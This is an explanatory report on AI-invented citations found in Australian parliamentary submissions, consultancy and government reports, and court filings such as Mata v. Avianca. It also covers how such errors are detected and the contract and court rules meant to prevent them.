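Australian parliamentary committees invite evidence from the public, so the first check on a submission is the author's own. *The Guardian*'s Australian newsroom wrote a program that extracted the references from submissions to the current parliament and compared them with academic databases. Journalists then examined the submissions with many unmatched references by hand. They found at least 39 submissions with apparently invented references, according to Shorouk News. Some authors hadn't known that AI could invent sources, while others had known but hadn't checked carefully enough.

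Some of this material reached the committees' own reports, according to *Il Parlamento australiano è invaso da studi inventati dall'IA* (2026), the Italian news agency AGI's account of the investigation. One submission, to an inquiry into family violence and suicide, attributed an invented reference to the psychologist Divna Haslam and misrepresented her team's findings. Drilldown Reports, which wrote the submission, told the newspaper that it had later spotted the errors but had missed the deadline for corrections. Its spokesperson also blamed human error for the failure to upload the right document.

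Looking up the reference online could have made it seem genuine. Google's AI summary described the invented Haslam paper as if it were real. In some other cases, Google's summary and ChatGPT cited the submission containing a false reference as the source for that reference. A search for an invented title used to return nothing useful, which was a warning. Checkers now need to go to the journal's contents page or the author's publication list, as the legal assistant did in the HHS case.

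Committees sometimes catch such material themselves. Downie (2026) writes in *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms* that a Senate inquiry into climate misinformation reported fake AI-generated content in some of the submissions it received.

### How strong the evidence of AI use is

People made up sources and copied references wrongly long before chatbots existed, so a false citation doesn't prove that somebody used AI. The evidence of AI use in these cases ranges from a written admission to an educated guess.

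| Document | Evidence that AI produced the false sources |
|---|---|
| Deloitte's Australian report | Deloitte confirmed it in an email to Australia's finance department |
| US children's health report | Some web addresses contained "oaicite", a marker associated with ChatGPT |
| ENISA's reports | ENISA admitted using AI, but only for "minor editorial revisions" |
| Australian submissions | Drilldown Reports admitted using AI for research, but the evidence varies between authors |
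| South Africa's draft policy | The minister called unverified AI citations "the most plausible explanation" |
| HHS funding notices | The judge called such errors "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" |

In the last two cases, AI use is inferred from the kind of error. The inference is reasonable because attributing plausible but non-existent articles to real authors is a typical language model error. But neither the minister nor the judge identified the tool or the person who used it.

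More than 100 of the Australian submissions contained links with tags associated with ChatGPT, according to Shorouk News. Such a tag shows that someone probably used ChatGPT to find the source. It does not show that the source is false, because ChatGPT can add the tag to links to real pages.

Reviewers can catch an invented article by trying to open the reference, whether a person or a chatbot invented it. The cause matters more for prevention, because an organisation that wrongly blames a chatbot may ban the tool without addressing a careless researcher or an impossible deadline.

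### Court filings

Courts have by far the longest public record of fabricated sources. *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually invented case law. The list had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. According to the software company Vaquill, it had 2,184 by 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States.

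That is an increase of about five a day, though not necessarily in new incidents, since Charlotin also adds older cases as he learns of them. The list includes some cases in which AI use was only alleged. Burton analysed the 342 US cases up to October 2025 in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* and found that the courts treated AI use as "implied" in most of them.

The best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* in New York, shows that lawyers may not correct false citations even when asked to check them. In 2023, lawyers suing an airline filed a document citing at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, they stood by them and filed supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written and which contained more false citations. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client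 and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. According to Charlotin, the punishment was mainly for what the lawyers did after the challenge. They might have faced little more than embarrassment if they had corrected the filing promptly.

In June 2025 the High Court of England and Wales dealt with two cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases. She denied using AI, and the court thought that either her denial was untrue or she had included the false citations deliberately. In the other, 18 of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist. The solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI. The court didn't start contempt proceedings but referred the lawyers to their regulators. It also held that guidance to the profession alone was not enough, and called on heads of chambers and managing partners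 to take practical measures.

Other penalties have varied widely. The largest fine in Burton's analysis was $31,100. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000, ordered a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice, and still granted part of the lawyer's request. Charlotin told AFP that lawyers sometimes win despite hallucinated citations because they are right on the merits. Linda Kevins, a New York judge, pointed out in a January ruling that the other side pays for the time its lawyers spend looking for cases that don't exist. She also warned of the harm to judges whose names are falsely attached to invented opinions.

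Some courts now require checks before filing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a new US state court rule requiring filers to verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Such checks should catch invented cases but may miss real cases that don't support the lawyer's argument.

Lawyers use AI more than they did in 2023, and judges and opponents have learned to look for false citations, so the rising count doesn't show that sanctions have failed.

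### Why invented citations dominate the record

An outsider can expose an invented citation without special access, because the reference is in a public document and the journal's contents page is online. The error is also easy to explain to a newspaper. Misread sources and weak conclusions take much longer to find, and the organisation can dismiss a complaint about a conclusion as a difference of opinion.

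Outsiders expose invented sources more often than misstatements of real ones, which distorts the public record, including OWASP's incident data. Suppose 100 reports contain an invented source and another 100 misstate a real one, and outsiders expose 30% of the inventions but only 2% of the misstatements. The public would know of 32 faulty reports, and 30 of them (94%) would contain invented sources, although the true share is half.

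The real figures fit this pattern. Invented cases and citations appeared in 91% of Burton's US cases. In Onweller and colleagues' tests of leading research tools, unsupported claims were far more common than dead links. The comparison is loose because the court cases mostly involved older tools and a different task.

Errors are also more likely to be found when a document has readers with a reason to check it, which most internal reports lack. Lawyers have opponents with the time, skill and financial motive to check every citation, which is why courts find misrepresented cases as well as fabricated ones. Charlotin's entry for *Mata v. Avianca* lists seven misrepresented cases and ten fabricated ones. The HHS notices received the same scrutiny only because somebody sued. Information Age's *Australian academics caught in generative AI scandal* reports that a group of Australian academics apologised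 to the Senate in 2023 for false allegations that Google's Bard chatbot had generated about large consulting firms. Those firms had a strong reason to read the submission closely.

Known cases also exclude false references that internal review removed, and the count of 39 Australian submissions can't be turned into a meaningful error rate. *The Guardian*'s program looked for references that don't exist, so it would have missed a submission with AI-written false claims and no references.

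Some of the people who count these cases have a commercial interest in the problem. GPTZero, which has published counts of hallucinated citations, sells AI detection tools. Charlotin has developed an automated reference checker and offers demonstrations of it on the database page. These interests don't make their findings wrong, and anyone can look up a citation they call false. The interests are a stronger reason to doubt estimates that rely on software to classify passages as AI-written, because readers can't confirm those classifications.

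### Changes to contracts and review

Deloitte had a similar failure in Canada, where its 526-page healthcare report for the government of Newfoundland and Labrador contained false citations. The firm corrected and reissued the report. According to iAfrica, the Canadian government has since changed its standard request for proposals to require bidders to disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning". The government may assess the risks before or after it awards the contract.

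A disclosure form can show the client where to look for errors, but someone still has to check. The bidder also fills it in before the work begins, so it may not cover an analyst who is short of a reference six months later and uses a tool that nobody planned to use. A stricter clause would require the supplier to deliver a copy of each source with the relevant passage marked. The client could then check a sample in an afternoon, and the supplier would have no genuine copy of an invented source. But a chatbot can fabricate the copy too, as *Mata v. Avianca* shows, so the client should obtain a few of the sources independently.

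ENISA and HHS could each have caught their errors with a check that outsiders later carried out using little more than a web browser. Both seem to have lacked a person whose job was to open the references before publication. Chiara Gallese, a legal researcher quoted by iAfrica, similarly criticised ENISA for having no mandatory verification step and no clear rule on AI use.

There is little evidence yet that any of these changes reduces errors. The public accounts of the Canadian clause and the US filing rule don't include error rates from before and after. The HHS notices appeared 13 months after the children's health report, under the same secretary, which suggests that public embarrassment isn't enough to prevent repeat errors. But different staff may have written the notices and the report, and one repeated failure doesn't show how many others the embarrassment prevented.
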